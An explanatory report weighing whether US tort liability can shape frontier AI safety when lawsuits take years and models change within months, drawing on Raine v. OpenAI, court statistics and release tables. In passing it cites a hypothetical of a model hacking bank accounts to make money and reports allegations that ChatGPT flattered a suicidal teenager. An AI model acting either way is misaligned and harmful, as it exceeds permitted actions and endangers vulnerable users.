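# Litigation timelines and AI model release cycles as a limit on safety governance by liability

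## The timing objection and the liability system it is aimed at

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, usually for money, called damages. In the United States, it already applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law to largely govern their work until the country adopts stronger rules on developing and releasing models. People dispute whether it can make developers more careful, partly because a lawsuit over a harmful product can take years, while a frontier developer replaces its models within months.

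One case against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, shows the mismatch. On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco and asked for a jury. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on a model called GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Five days later a judge joined the Raines' suit to eleven others, over the Raines' opposition, and paused all twelve until a new trial judge could take charge. The order, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), created a coordinated proceeding (JCCP), which gathers similar cases from several California counties before one judge. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 171 days after the Raines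 filed and before any jury had heard evidence about the model. Outside programmers could still use it in their own software. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

A verdict for the Raines would therefore concern a model that ChatGPT's users can no longer select. The question is whether such a verdict, or the prospect of one, can make a developer more careful with models it has not yet released.

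### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most American tort law is state law, and judges have made most of it case by case. Its central rule is a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The duty applies to AI companies even if no statute mentions AI.

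Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is damage of a kind the law recognises. The technical argument is usually about breach. A jury considers what a reasonably prudent developer would have done, given the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring the industry's customary precautions counts heavily against a defendant.

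Causation can be just as hard to establish. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that, according to the company, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Courts also generally refuse to hold defendants liable for injuries they could not have foreseen. This rule matters most when a third person misuses a model to hurt someone, because a court may find that unforeseeable misuse broke the chain of causation between the developer and the victim's injury.

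Product liability, which exists alongside negligence, makes a maker or seller liable for harm from a defective product. A product has a design defect if the maker's choices left every copy unreasonably dangerous. A failure to warn means not telling users about a risk they needed to know about. In their memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs who asked for coordination complained of several design choices in ChatGPT, including a persistent memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

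Under strict liability, unlike negligence, the defendant must pay even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and to some product claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, that varies from state to state, although it is often called strict across the board. In 2024 they also found little case law on whether software counts as a product, and the most common answer was that it does not unless it is part of a physical object. The Raines claimed both strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn, so a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would not necessarily end their case.

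A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills, lost income, pain and a family's bereavement. Punitive damages are an additional award meant to punish and discourage especially bad conduct. Carelessness alone does not justify them. In California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

### From complaint to appeal

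A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The defendant may answer it, or may first ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the law gives no remedy even if every allegation is true. If the case survives, discovery begins, and each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. This is often the longest stage. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the ChatGPT cases told the court to expect terabytes of stored data and depositions of many company employees and experts. After discovery, the parties usually ask the judge to exclude the other side's experts, or to decide the case without a trial because no real dispute of fact remains. The trial comes only after all this, and is followed by a verdict, a judgment and, quite possibly, an appeal that can send the whole case back for a second trial.

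The later steps alone take months. A multidistrict litigation (MDL) gathers many similar federal cases before one judge. In one MDL in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Case Management Order No. 10* set 7 May 2025 for the opening briefs on experts and on deciding claims without trial, 16 July for argument on them, and 18 September for the parties' joint trial papers. Even with no delay, this schedule left more than four months between the first of these briefs and the last papers before trial. Between those dates, the judge also scheduled a hearing on which cases to try first as bellwethers, test trials that help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

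Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the vast majority of tort cases are dismissed or settled, and that very few reach trial. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, claims that are litigated to the end take "several years or even decades" from filing to final judgment.

### Two purposes, and why delay affects them differently

Lawyers usually say the practical purposes of tort law are to compensate the injured and to deter careless behaviour. Some add a moral purpose. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), for example, lists righting wrongs as a separate aim.

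Delay harms victims but does not prevent them from being compensated. A family paid in the sixth year has waited far too long, but it still receives at least part of the money. Ball cites estimates that roughly half of what defendants pay in tort litigation reaches the victims, with the rest going to lawyers and administration. Deterrence, by contrast, depends on decisions made before release, when a developer chooses how long to test a model and which safeguards to build. Any damages come long afterwards, so the threat of liability makes the model safer only if the people making those decisions give weight to what the developer might have to pay later.

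This section focuses on deterrence because governing the safety of frontier models means preventing injuries, including some so large that no company could pay for them. A system that only paid victims afterwards would not do this.

### The objection, step by step

The case against relying on liability can be set out as follows.

1. Lawsuits over harm from AI take years.
2. Frontier developers replace their models within months.
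3. Judgments therefore arrive too late to affect the conduct they judge.
4. Rules that a developer must meet before or while it releases a model, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, do not have this defect.

Conclusion: liability cannot govern the safety of frontier models.

The first two steps are factual claims, and the dates in the Raine case fit both. The third is a problem because, taken literally, it is true of every court judgment. Courts rule on things that have already happened, and a ruling about a collapsed bridge cannot change how the engineers built it. If that were enough to prevent deterrence, liability could not deter bridge builders either, and the pace of AI releases would be irrelevant. The pace matters only if two further assumptions are true, and the argument usually leaves both unstated.

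One assumption is that only judgments change how firms behave. But a company may also change course when its lawyers warn of future suits, when its insurer raises the premium, or when a judge refuses to dismiss a case against another company. Liability would then affect conduct well before any verdict, and perhaps before any injury. The third step ignores this effect, called anticipatory deterrence, in which companies take care now because they expect liability later. Van der Merwe and colleagues even suggest that slow litigation can strengthen the incentive to be careful, because companies dread years in court and the settlements that end them. However, they also point out that competition can weaken a company's incentive to proceed responsibly, and a company could easily give more weight to a rival's launch next month than to a cost it may have to pay in six years, if at all. Which effect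 is stronger depends on how companies behave, which can't be inferred from two release dates.

The other assumption is that a court's decision about one model has little bearing on the next. That would be true if the harm came from a quirk that disappeared with the model. But the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that their case would put on trial whether OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to get ahead in the AI race. That question concerns how OpenAI makes release decisions, which it has to do for every new model.

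Some of a model's design also carries over to its successors. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that users had liked the model's conversational style and warmth, that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Warmth is different from the flattery the plaintiffs complain of, and a developer may well keep the warmth while removing the flattery. Still, a ruling on how a chatbot may talk to a suicidal teenager would plainly concern the successors of the model in the case.

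The assumption is more plausible where models gain new abilities. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a possible case in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts to do so. A verdict about a chatbot's conversations would do little to help its developer prevent that. So the faster the kinds of harm change, the less useful each judgment is as a guide. The rate at which developers release new versions is only a rough measure of how fast those harms change.

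A narrower objection about timing applies even if firms respond to the mere threat of a suit. Judges develop tort doctrine only as cases reach them, and most cases settle first. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore worry that doctrine may develop too slowly to give developers well-calibrated incentives. A company can fear liability and still not know which tests or safeguards a jury would accept as reasonable care. It might then spend too little on precautions or spend heavily on the wrong ones. Evidence that companies fear lawsuits answers the numbered argument about late punishment, but not this objection about late guidance.

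The fourth step needs its own support. Unlike a future verdict, a rule in force on the day of release binds on that day, but somebody has to write it first and rewrite it as the technology changes. Van der Merwe and colleagues count adaptability in tort's favour because a court can judge the precautions in a particular case after the event, while a regulator has to foresee them. Ball, who is critical of tort in this field, doubts that traditional regulators could adapt quickly enough either.

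Even if all four steps were sound, the conclusion would be too strong, because they would show only that liability cannot govern AI safety on its own. Liability might still supplement rules made in advance, for instance by making it more expensive to break them.

### Who holds what

Writers who disagree about liability for frontier developers mostly do so for reasons other than delay. Ball thinks tort is "ill-suited" to governing frontier development, chiefly because developers would answer for their customers' misuse of a technology with almost unlimited uses, under standards written by inexpert judges and juries. He would offer developers who accept private oversight a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they meet a stated standard. He also fears that one bad ruling could knock the American industry off course, which makes sense only if rulings affect far more than the model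 in dispute. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung regard tort as a useful but slow complement to regulation, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Ramakrishnan's later article defends negligence, with qualifications, as the best doctrinal basis for liability in this field, but warns that the threat of suits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, and urgently calls for rules before release. AI Frontiers considers heavy reliance on tort premature while norms around AI are still forming. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, wants stronger liability, including strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI.

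## How long lawsuits take

The timing objection starts from the claim that lawsuits over harm from AI take years. Few such suits have run their full course, so the best evidence is how long American courts take to resolve civil cases in general. A federal case that goes to trial usually takes nearly three years to get there, and an appeal takes most of another year. But very few cases go to trial, and most of the rest end far sooner, so official figures for the length of a lawsuit can differ by a factor of five depending on whether they cover all cases or only those that go to trial.

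### Time to trial in the federal courts

The median time to trial for civil cases in U.S. federal district courts was 33.7 months in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). This figure covers only cases that reached trial. Over the previous five years, the median ranged from 28.3 months in the year to June 2021 to 35.7 months in the year to June 2023.

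Courts reached civil trials faster a decade ago. U.S. Courts' *Table T-3* for the year to September 2015 lists 2,584 completed civil trials, with a median wait of 26.8 months. The same table for the year to September 2025 lists 1,495 trials, 42% fewer, with a median wait of 34.8 months, eight months longer.

The U.S. Courts' *Explanation of Selected Terms* defines the interval from filing to trial as the time between the day a case is filed and the day its trial begins. The figure therefore excludes the trial itself, any motions after the verdict, and the appeal, as well as cases that settled before trial or are still pending. In June 2026, 125,478 civil cases, or 26.2% of those pending, were more than three years old. Any of these that go to trial will be recorded as taking more than three years to get there.

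The wait for a civil trial depends heavily on the court. In the year to September 2025, the median was 15.6 months in the Eastern District of Virginia and 62.4 months in New Jersey. The Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley and hears many AI cases, held 38 civil trials, with a median wait of 38.9 months. The median there was 44.4 months for jury trials and 21.1 months for trials before a judge alone. The gap was smaller nationally, with medians of 37.0 and 28.6 months. People suing over injuries usually want a jury, as the Raines do, so the jury figures are the better guide to their cases. But the Northern District held only 28 jury trials that year, so a few unusual cases could change its jury median considerably.

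U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* reports how long civil cases take from filing to their end, whether or not they reach trial. It covers 355,243 cases that ended in the year to September 2025. Only 1,462 of them (0.4%) reached trial, and those took a median of 30.7 months. In the Northern District of California, 32 cases reached trial, and they took a median of 36.9 months.

The 30.7-month figure is shorter than the time-to-trial figures, even though it runs to the end of the case, which comes after the trial begins. The different years explain little of this, because the median time to trial in the year to September 2025 was 34.8 months. The explanation must be that the tables include different cases. *Table C-5* leaves out prisoners' petitions, disputes over the government's taking of land, and a few other categories. *Table T-3* leaves out trials before magistrate judges, who can try civil cases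 if both sides consent, while *Table C-5* lists no such exclusion.

Prisoners' suits probably explain part of the gap between the two tables. In the Eastern District of California, which has many state prisons, the median is 66.8 months in *Table T-3* and 50.5 months in *Table C-5*. The tables do not show how much each difference between them contributes to the national gap. The gap hardly affects the timing objection, because in both tables a case that goes to trial typically takes between two and a half and three years nationally.

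### How one group of cases distorted the average

*Table C-5* also gives a median of 15.6 months for all 355,243 cases, with or without a trial, but that figure is a badly misleading measure of how long a federal lawsuit takes.

A single court produced most of the distortion. The Northern District of Florida closed 148,428 cases that year, 42% of the national total, at a median of 47.7 months. Nearly all of these were almost certainly claims that earplugs sold by the manufacturer 3M had failed to protect soldiers' hearing, though the litigation is not named in the table. A judge of that court was handling the earplug MDL, which had taken in more than 390,000 cases. She declared on 19 September 2025 that none remained, according to Bloomberg Law's *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases* (2025). At the start of December 2024, the law firm Miller & Zois had counted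 148,528 earplug cases still pending, about as many as the court closed in the year covered by the table.

Half of the year's cases, about 177,600, ended in less than 15.6 months. If nearly all the earplug cases took longer than that, then about 86% of the other 206,815 cases took less, so 15.6 months was close to the slow end of the range for an ordinary federal case.

The earplug cases also affected the previous year's figures. In the year to September 2024, the same Florida court closed 140,479 cases at a median of 43.4 months (U.S. Courts, *Table C-5*, 2024). The courts' administrative office attributed a 14% fall in pending federal cases to 3M's $6 billion settlement (Field, 2025, *3M's $6B Deal In Earplug MDL Cut Federal Caseload 14%*).

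The median time for all civil cases fell from 22.5 months in the year to June 2025 to 6.9 months in the year to June 2026, once most of the earplug cases had closed. The drop reflected the change in the mix of cases rather than faster judges. Over the same period, the median time to trial barely changed, from 34.1 months to 33.7, because almost none of the closed earplug cases had gone to trial.

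A typical federal lawsuit ends in about seven months, but one that goes to trial typically takes nearly three years to get there. The timing objection is about judgments, so the longer figure applies when a judgment follows a trial. The shorter figure is useful for estimating when a company will be done with a lawsuit.

### State courts

The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco are in a state court, so the federal figures do not apply. California measures time to disposition, which runs from filing to whatever ends the case in the trial court. The Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* (2026) gives figures for civil cases worth more than $35,000 in the year to June 2025. The courts disposed of 65% within a year (the state's target is 75%), 78% within 18 months (target 85%) and 86% within two years (target 100%).

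Juries decided 768 of the 198,537 cases in this group, or 0.4%. The share was slightly higher, about 0.6%, in suits over personal injury, wrongful death and property damage, where juries decided 414 of about 66,000 cases. These statewide totals are incomplete because several large counties, including San Diego, Sacramento and Riverside, did not report how their civil cases ended, though San Francisco did.

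Other states have few jury trials too. *How Low Can They Go?*, by the consumer group Center for Justice & Democracy, collects state figures for 2024. Across states, the share of tort cases resolved by juries ranged from 0% to 2.3%. The range was almost the same for product liability cases, except in three states with very small caseloads, where a handful of trials made up a larger share.

The California figures do not give a separate wait time for jury trials. A suit over a death, with experts on both sides and extensive electronic evidence, is more likely than most to be among the 14% that last over two years. The statewide percentages are therefore a poor guide to when a jury might hear the Raines' case, although it would be normal for a simpler case to finish within two years.

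### When thousands of people sue

Litigation over a widely used product can involve thousands of plaintiffs, and resolving all their cases takes much longer than trying one. Rabiej (2022), in *Duration of Large MDLs (more than 1,000 cases)*, listed 46 federal multidistrict litigations (MDLs) with more than 1,000 cases that had begun since 2007. By January 2022, 16 of them had ended, apart from a few leftover cases. Nine of the 16 had lasted eight years or more, and the longest had lasted 11.3. Their median duration works out to about 8.1 years, although one took only two. The other 30 were still open, including four that had begun more than ten years earlier.

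The list of finished MDLs is biased toward short durations among the newer ones. An MDL that began in 2016 could be on it only if it ended within about six years, and slower ones from the same year were still pending.

An MDL's total length exaggerates how long most claimants wait. The proceeding stays open until nearly every case has left it, and judges can hold bellwether (test) trials years before that. 3M lost several of these trials in the earplug litigation, then settled on 29 August 2023 (3M, 2023), about two years before the MDL closed. Each claimant could choose whether to join the settlement, so clearing the docket meant processing several hundred thousand separate decisions.

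Rabiej's list therefore measures how long the whole dispute lasts. It cannot show when the first important ruling came.

### Before the complaint

Court statistics measure time from the filing of the complaint, but a product may have been in use for years by then. Somebody first has to suffer harm, connect it to the product and find a lawyer willing to bring the case. This happened quickly in the Raines' case. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued that August, about 15 months after the release.

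The earplug cases took far longer to emerge. According to Neural IT, a company that sells services to law firms, the earplugs were standard military issue from 2003 to 2015. A competitor of 3M filed a whistleblower suit in 2016, alleging that 3M and the subsidiary that made the earplugs had known of the design flaw by 2000. Verus' *3M Combat Arms Earplug Litigation* reports that 3M paid $9.1 million in 2018 to settle that suit without admitting liability, and that the federal courts gathered the injury claims into an MDL in April 2019. That was 16 years after the earplugs became standard issue. Hearing loss comes on gradually and has many possible causes, so a veteran could easily have it for years without suspecting the earplugs.

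The time it takes to discover an AI model's role in a harm could vary widely. When someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the family may find the conversations on a phone within days. If a criminal uses a model to help break into a company's computers, the victims may not learn for years, or ever, that a model was involved.

Limitation periods, the legal deadlines for bringing a claim, restrict this delay to some extent. California allows two years for personal injury or wrongful death claims. For injuries, its courts can delay the start of this period until the plaintiff has reason to suspect that someone's wrongdoing caused the harm, and they generally pause it while an injured child is under 18. A lawsuit can therefore begin long after the product's release, even with a two-year deadline. Some American states add an absolute cut-off, called a statute of repose, which usually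 runs from the sale of the product, whether or not the victim knew of the injury.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, sets two deadlines. Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Unless they have already sued, their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear.

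A short filing deadline brings lawsuits forward, which helps deterrence, but it also bars claims from people whose injuries emerge late. Starting the deadline when the injury is discovered allows those claims, but judgments come later.

### After the verdict

A lawsuit can continue after the jury's verdict. In federal court, the losing side has 28 days after judgment to ask the trial judge for a new trial or a different result. If it does, it normally has 30 days from the judge's ruling on that request to appeal.

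Federal appeals courts are faster than trial courts. In the year to September 2025, they took a median of 10.2 months from the notice of appeal to the final decision in civil and criminal appeals decided on their merits, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*. In the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, the median was 12.0 months. Written arguments alone took a median of 7.0 months there.

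The same table gives 33.6 months from the original filing in the lower court to the decision on appeal. This is not a good estimate of the total time for a case with a trial, because it includes criminal cases and many civil cases that a judge dismissed early. A plaintiff who waits three years for a trial has already spent more than 33.6 months in court before an appeal begins.

California's state appeals courts can take longer. In the year to June 2025, one in ten civil appeals took more than 800 days, or about two years and two months, from the notice of appeal to the decision, according to the Judicial Council of California. The courts reversed the lower court in 18% of all the civil appeals they decided.

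### Why some cases move quickly

*Musk v. Altman* reached a jury in less than half the usual time. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company and its executives in the Northern District of California on 5 August 2024. He accused them of breaking the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of AI safety. Jury selection began less than 21 months later, on 27 April 2026, and the jury decided for OpenAI on 18 May. Even counting from Musk's earlier suit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court in February 2024, the verdict took under 27 months.

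The case probably moved faster because it had one plaintiff and concerned what a small group of people had promised each other and what they did afterwards. Nobody had to prove the medical cause of an injury. OpenAI was also changing its corporate structure during the case, and in November 2024 Musk asked for an order to stop the change, which gave everyone a reason to get to the evidence early. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims, leaving fewer for trial.

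An injury suit against a developer has some of these advantages if it concerns one person and the conversations are on record. It usually lacks others, because proving causation requires experts and discovery takes a long time. If a judge joins the suit to similar ones, as happened with the Raines' case, its pace also depends on the other cases.

The figures for the Eastern District of Virginia and for trials without a jury suggest that how long a lawsuit takes also depends on the court and the type of trial. But part of the difference between jury and non-jury trials may come from the cases themselves, since parties may be more willing to let a judge decide a simple dispute. An injury plaintiff who gave up the right to a jury therefore could not count on saving the full 23 months between the jury and non-jury medians in the Northern District of California.

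A quick ruling is also not always useful. The jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so its verdict did not determine whether OpenAI had broken any promise and gave other developers very little guidance on how to behave.

### From release to final judgment

The table uses these figures to give rough estimates of when a court would finally decide three hypothetical lawsuits over a model released on 1 January 2027.

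In the fast case, the plaintiff sues six months after the model's release, the wait for trial is the median for the Eastern District of Virginia, the trial court finishes a month after the trial begins, and neither side appeals. In the middle case, the plaintiff sues 15 months after release, as the Raines did. The wait for trial and the length of the appeal are the national federal medians, with three months between them for the trial and later motions. In the slow case, the injury happens a year after release and the plaintiff sues at the end of California's two-year limitation period. The wait for a jury trial is the median for the Northern District of California, the trial and motions take six months, and the appeal takes the Ninth Circuit's median time. The six months before the fast complaint and the time allowed for trials and motions are assumptions, since the official tables do not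 measure them.

| Stage | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Complaint | July 2027 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Trial begins | October 2028 | January 2031 | September 2033 |
| Trial court finishes | November 2028 | April 2031 | March 2034 |
| Decision on appeal | No appeal | February 2032 | March 2035 |
| Total from release | 1.9 years | 5.2 years | 8.2 years |

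The totals are illustrations, because adding the medians for separate stages does not give the median for the whole process. Lawsuits can also take longer than the slow case. Half of the jury trials in the Northern District of California began later than the table assumes, and a successful appeal could lead to another trial. The earplug litigation took much longer, ending 22 years after the product became standard issue, when the MDL closed.

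The objection's first step is right about lawsuits that end in a judgment after trial, since even the fast case takes nearly two years from release, but it is wrong about most lawsuits. A federal case filed in July 2027 that took the current median time of 6.9 months would be over by February 2028, before the plaintiff in the middle case had sued.

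## How fast models change, and how the law treats a replaced product

The second step of the timing objection is that frontier developers replace their models within months, which their own records confirm. Since early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have typically released a new top model about every two and a half months, and Google about every five. But developers often keep an old model in service long after releasing its successor, and much of what is at issue in a lawsuit, such as how a company tests its models, carries over to the next release. Courts also use established methods to judge products that their makers have since replaced.

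### Release and retirement dates

The first table covers each developer's main line of top general-purpose models since February 2024. It leaves out smaller, cheaper and specialist models, as well as OpenAI's separate o1 and o3 series of reasoning models. A model's release date is the day outside programmers could first use it through the developer's API, which lets other software call the model. Previews count as releases because Google offered some of its top models only in that form.

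Most of the release dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's notes on its Gemini API. The retirement dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and similar notices by OpenAI and Google. The date for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software stays in support, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* is the source for Google's most recent changes.

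| Developer | Model | Release | End of API service, actual or scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Notice given April 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | None announced |
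| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | None announced |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | None announced |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | None announced |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | None announced |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | None announced |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
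| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Not before February 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Not before April 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Not before May 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Not before June 2027 |
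| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Not before September 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Not before November 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 | 29 September 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 9 December 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 |
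| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | None announced |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | None announced |

A few of Anthropic's launch dates are approximate. Those before November 2025 are the dates in the models' names, which can be some weeks earlier than the launch. The date for Fable 5.2 is an inference from Anthropic's promise not to retire it before 9 November 2027, since the earliest retirement date for the company's other active models is exactly a year after launch.

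The next table gives each developer's median release cycle, the time from one model's release to its successor's. It also shows how many of these cycles would fit into the median wait for trial, which is 33.7 months in federal courts nationwide and 44.4 months for jury trials in the Northern District of California.

| Developer | Median release cycle | Releases in 33.7 months | Releases in 44.4 months |
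|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76 days | 14 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 73 days | 14 | 19 |
| Google | 165 days | 6 | 8 |

These medians come from ten gaps between releases for OpenAI, nine for Anthropic and only six for Google. They also depend somewhat on which models are included. Adding o1 and o3 hardly changes OpenAI's median. Adding the three versions of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model that came out in the 14 months between Opus 3 and Opus 4 raises the company's median to 84 days.

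The pace has also quickened. All 28 models in the table came out within the past 33.7 months. OpenAI released 11 of them rather than 14 because it released no new model in this line for nine months after GPT-4o. Google's smaller Flash models have recently changed faster than its top ones. It released four of them, from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, in 106 days between May and September 2026, and withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash 56 days after launching it.

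### Old models stay in service

Developers keep older models in service after releasing new ones. Thirteen models in the table have a known end date, and their median time in service is about 16 months. The true median is probably higher, because this figure excludes models that developers have no immediate plans to retire. GPT-4o will have spent 32 months in OpenAI's API, almost as long as the median federal case takes to reach trial. At the other extreme, Google will begin sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon to another model after 63 days.

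Consumers tend to lose access sooner than businesses do. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release. Programmers can use it until April 2027. A company cannot fully withdraw a model once it has published the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and anyone who downloaded them can keep running the models whatever OpenAI later decides.

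The objection therefore holds on either measure, but it is much stronger when the delay is counted in releases. A verdict comes after a dozen or more newer models have been released, but it might come only a year or two after the model at issue is retired. An early ruling in the case could easily come while people are still using that model.

### What carries over to the next model

A new model has new weights, but its version number is a poor guide to how much else is new. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as members of the GPT-5 family, and a developer can change a model's behaviour by training it further instead of starting again.

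Other parts of the system last longer. In September 2024 OpenAI released omni-moderation, a separate model that checks text and images for harmful content. It was still in service in late November 2026, by which time the company had released ten new models in its main line. ChatGPT's memory, which the plaintiffs in San Francisco call a defect, is part of the application and can work with whichever model is running. A company's testing procedures, its release rules and the managers who apply them can also stay in place through many releases.

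The Raines' lawsuit is partly aimed at these lasting features. As well as damages, they asked the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, offer parental controls, end conversations about methods of self-harm and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. These requirements would apply to ChatGPT whatever model it used, so an order granted in 2028 would still cover OpenAI's next release.

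A plain award of damages would be less informative. Juries usually answer short questions, such as whether the design was defective and whether it caused the death, and they need not say which of several alleged design choices they blamed. If the plaintiffs criticise both the model's flattery and the company's hurried testing, a verdict in their favour would matter for later models but could leave engineers unsure which of the two to fix.

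### The Raine case by date

The table sets the main events in *Raine v. OpenAI* beside the newest OpenAI model from the first table on each date.

| Date | Event | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | Adam Raine begins using ChatGPT for schoolwork | GPT-4o |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam dies | GPT-4.5 |
| 26 August 2025 | His parents sue | GPT-5 |
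| 14 November 2025 | Other plaintiffs ask for coordination | GPT-5.1 |
| 3 February 2026 | A judge signs the coordination order | GPT-5.2 |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | GPT-5.2 |
| 1 December 2026 | The group has grown to 33 suits | GPT-6.2 Astra |

GPT-5 had been out for 19 days when the Raines sued, so even a trial held the day they filed would have concerned a model that already had a successor.

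OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time to switch and preferred the older model's style. A developer that restores a model decides again to supply it, this time with whatever the developer has learned since the first release.

The petition for coordination covered eight cases, including the Raines'. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, five concerned deaths, two of them of people under 18. The petitioners argued that the cases involved the same version of the same product. Four more suits joined before the hearing on 30 January 2026. The judge left out a thirteenth because the court had not received proof of proper notice. This helps explain why accounts differ on how many suits the coordinated case began with.

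OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court's order barred the parties from filing discovery motions or further challenges to the complaints during the pause, but still required them to discuss existing discovery disputes. The order made OpenAI's separate request for a pause unnecessary. Its immediate effect was that the Raines' case, already in discovery, had to wait for newer ones.

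In late 2026, families suing OpenAI over deaths were still finding out whether the company could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). If the Raines' case took the federal median time to reach trial, which is only a rough guide to a state court, the trial would begin in June 2028. GPT-4o would then be four years old, and at its median release pace OpenAI would have released seven or eight more models.

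### Judging a model by what its developer knew

Tort law has long dealt with products that are no longer on sale. Car makers change their models every year, and crash cases often concern cars that left production well before trial. Withdrawing a product prevents future injuries and the claims that would follow, but people it has already injured keep their claims. The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT therefore does not change what OpenAI owes the Raines, if anything.

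In a negligence claim, the jury must judge the developer's care by the knowledge available at the time. In a design defect claim, many states require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the maker could have produced at acceptable cost when it sold the product.

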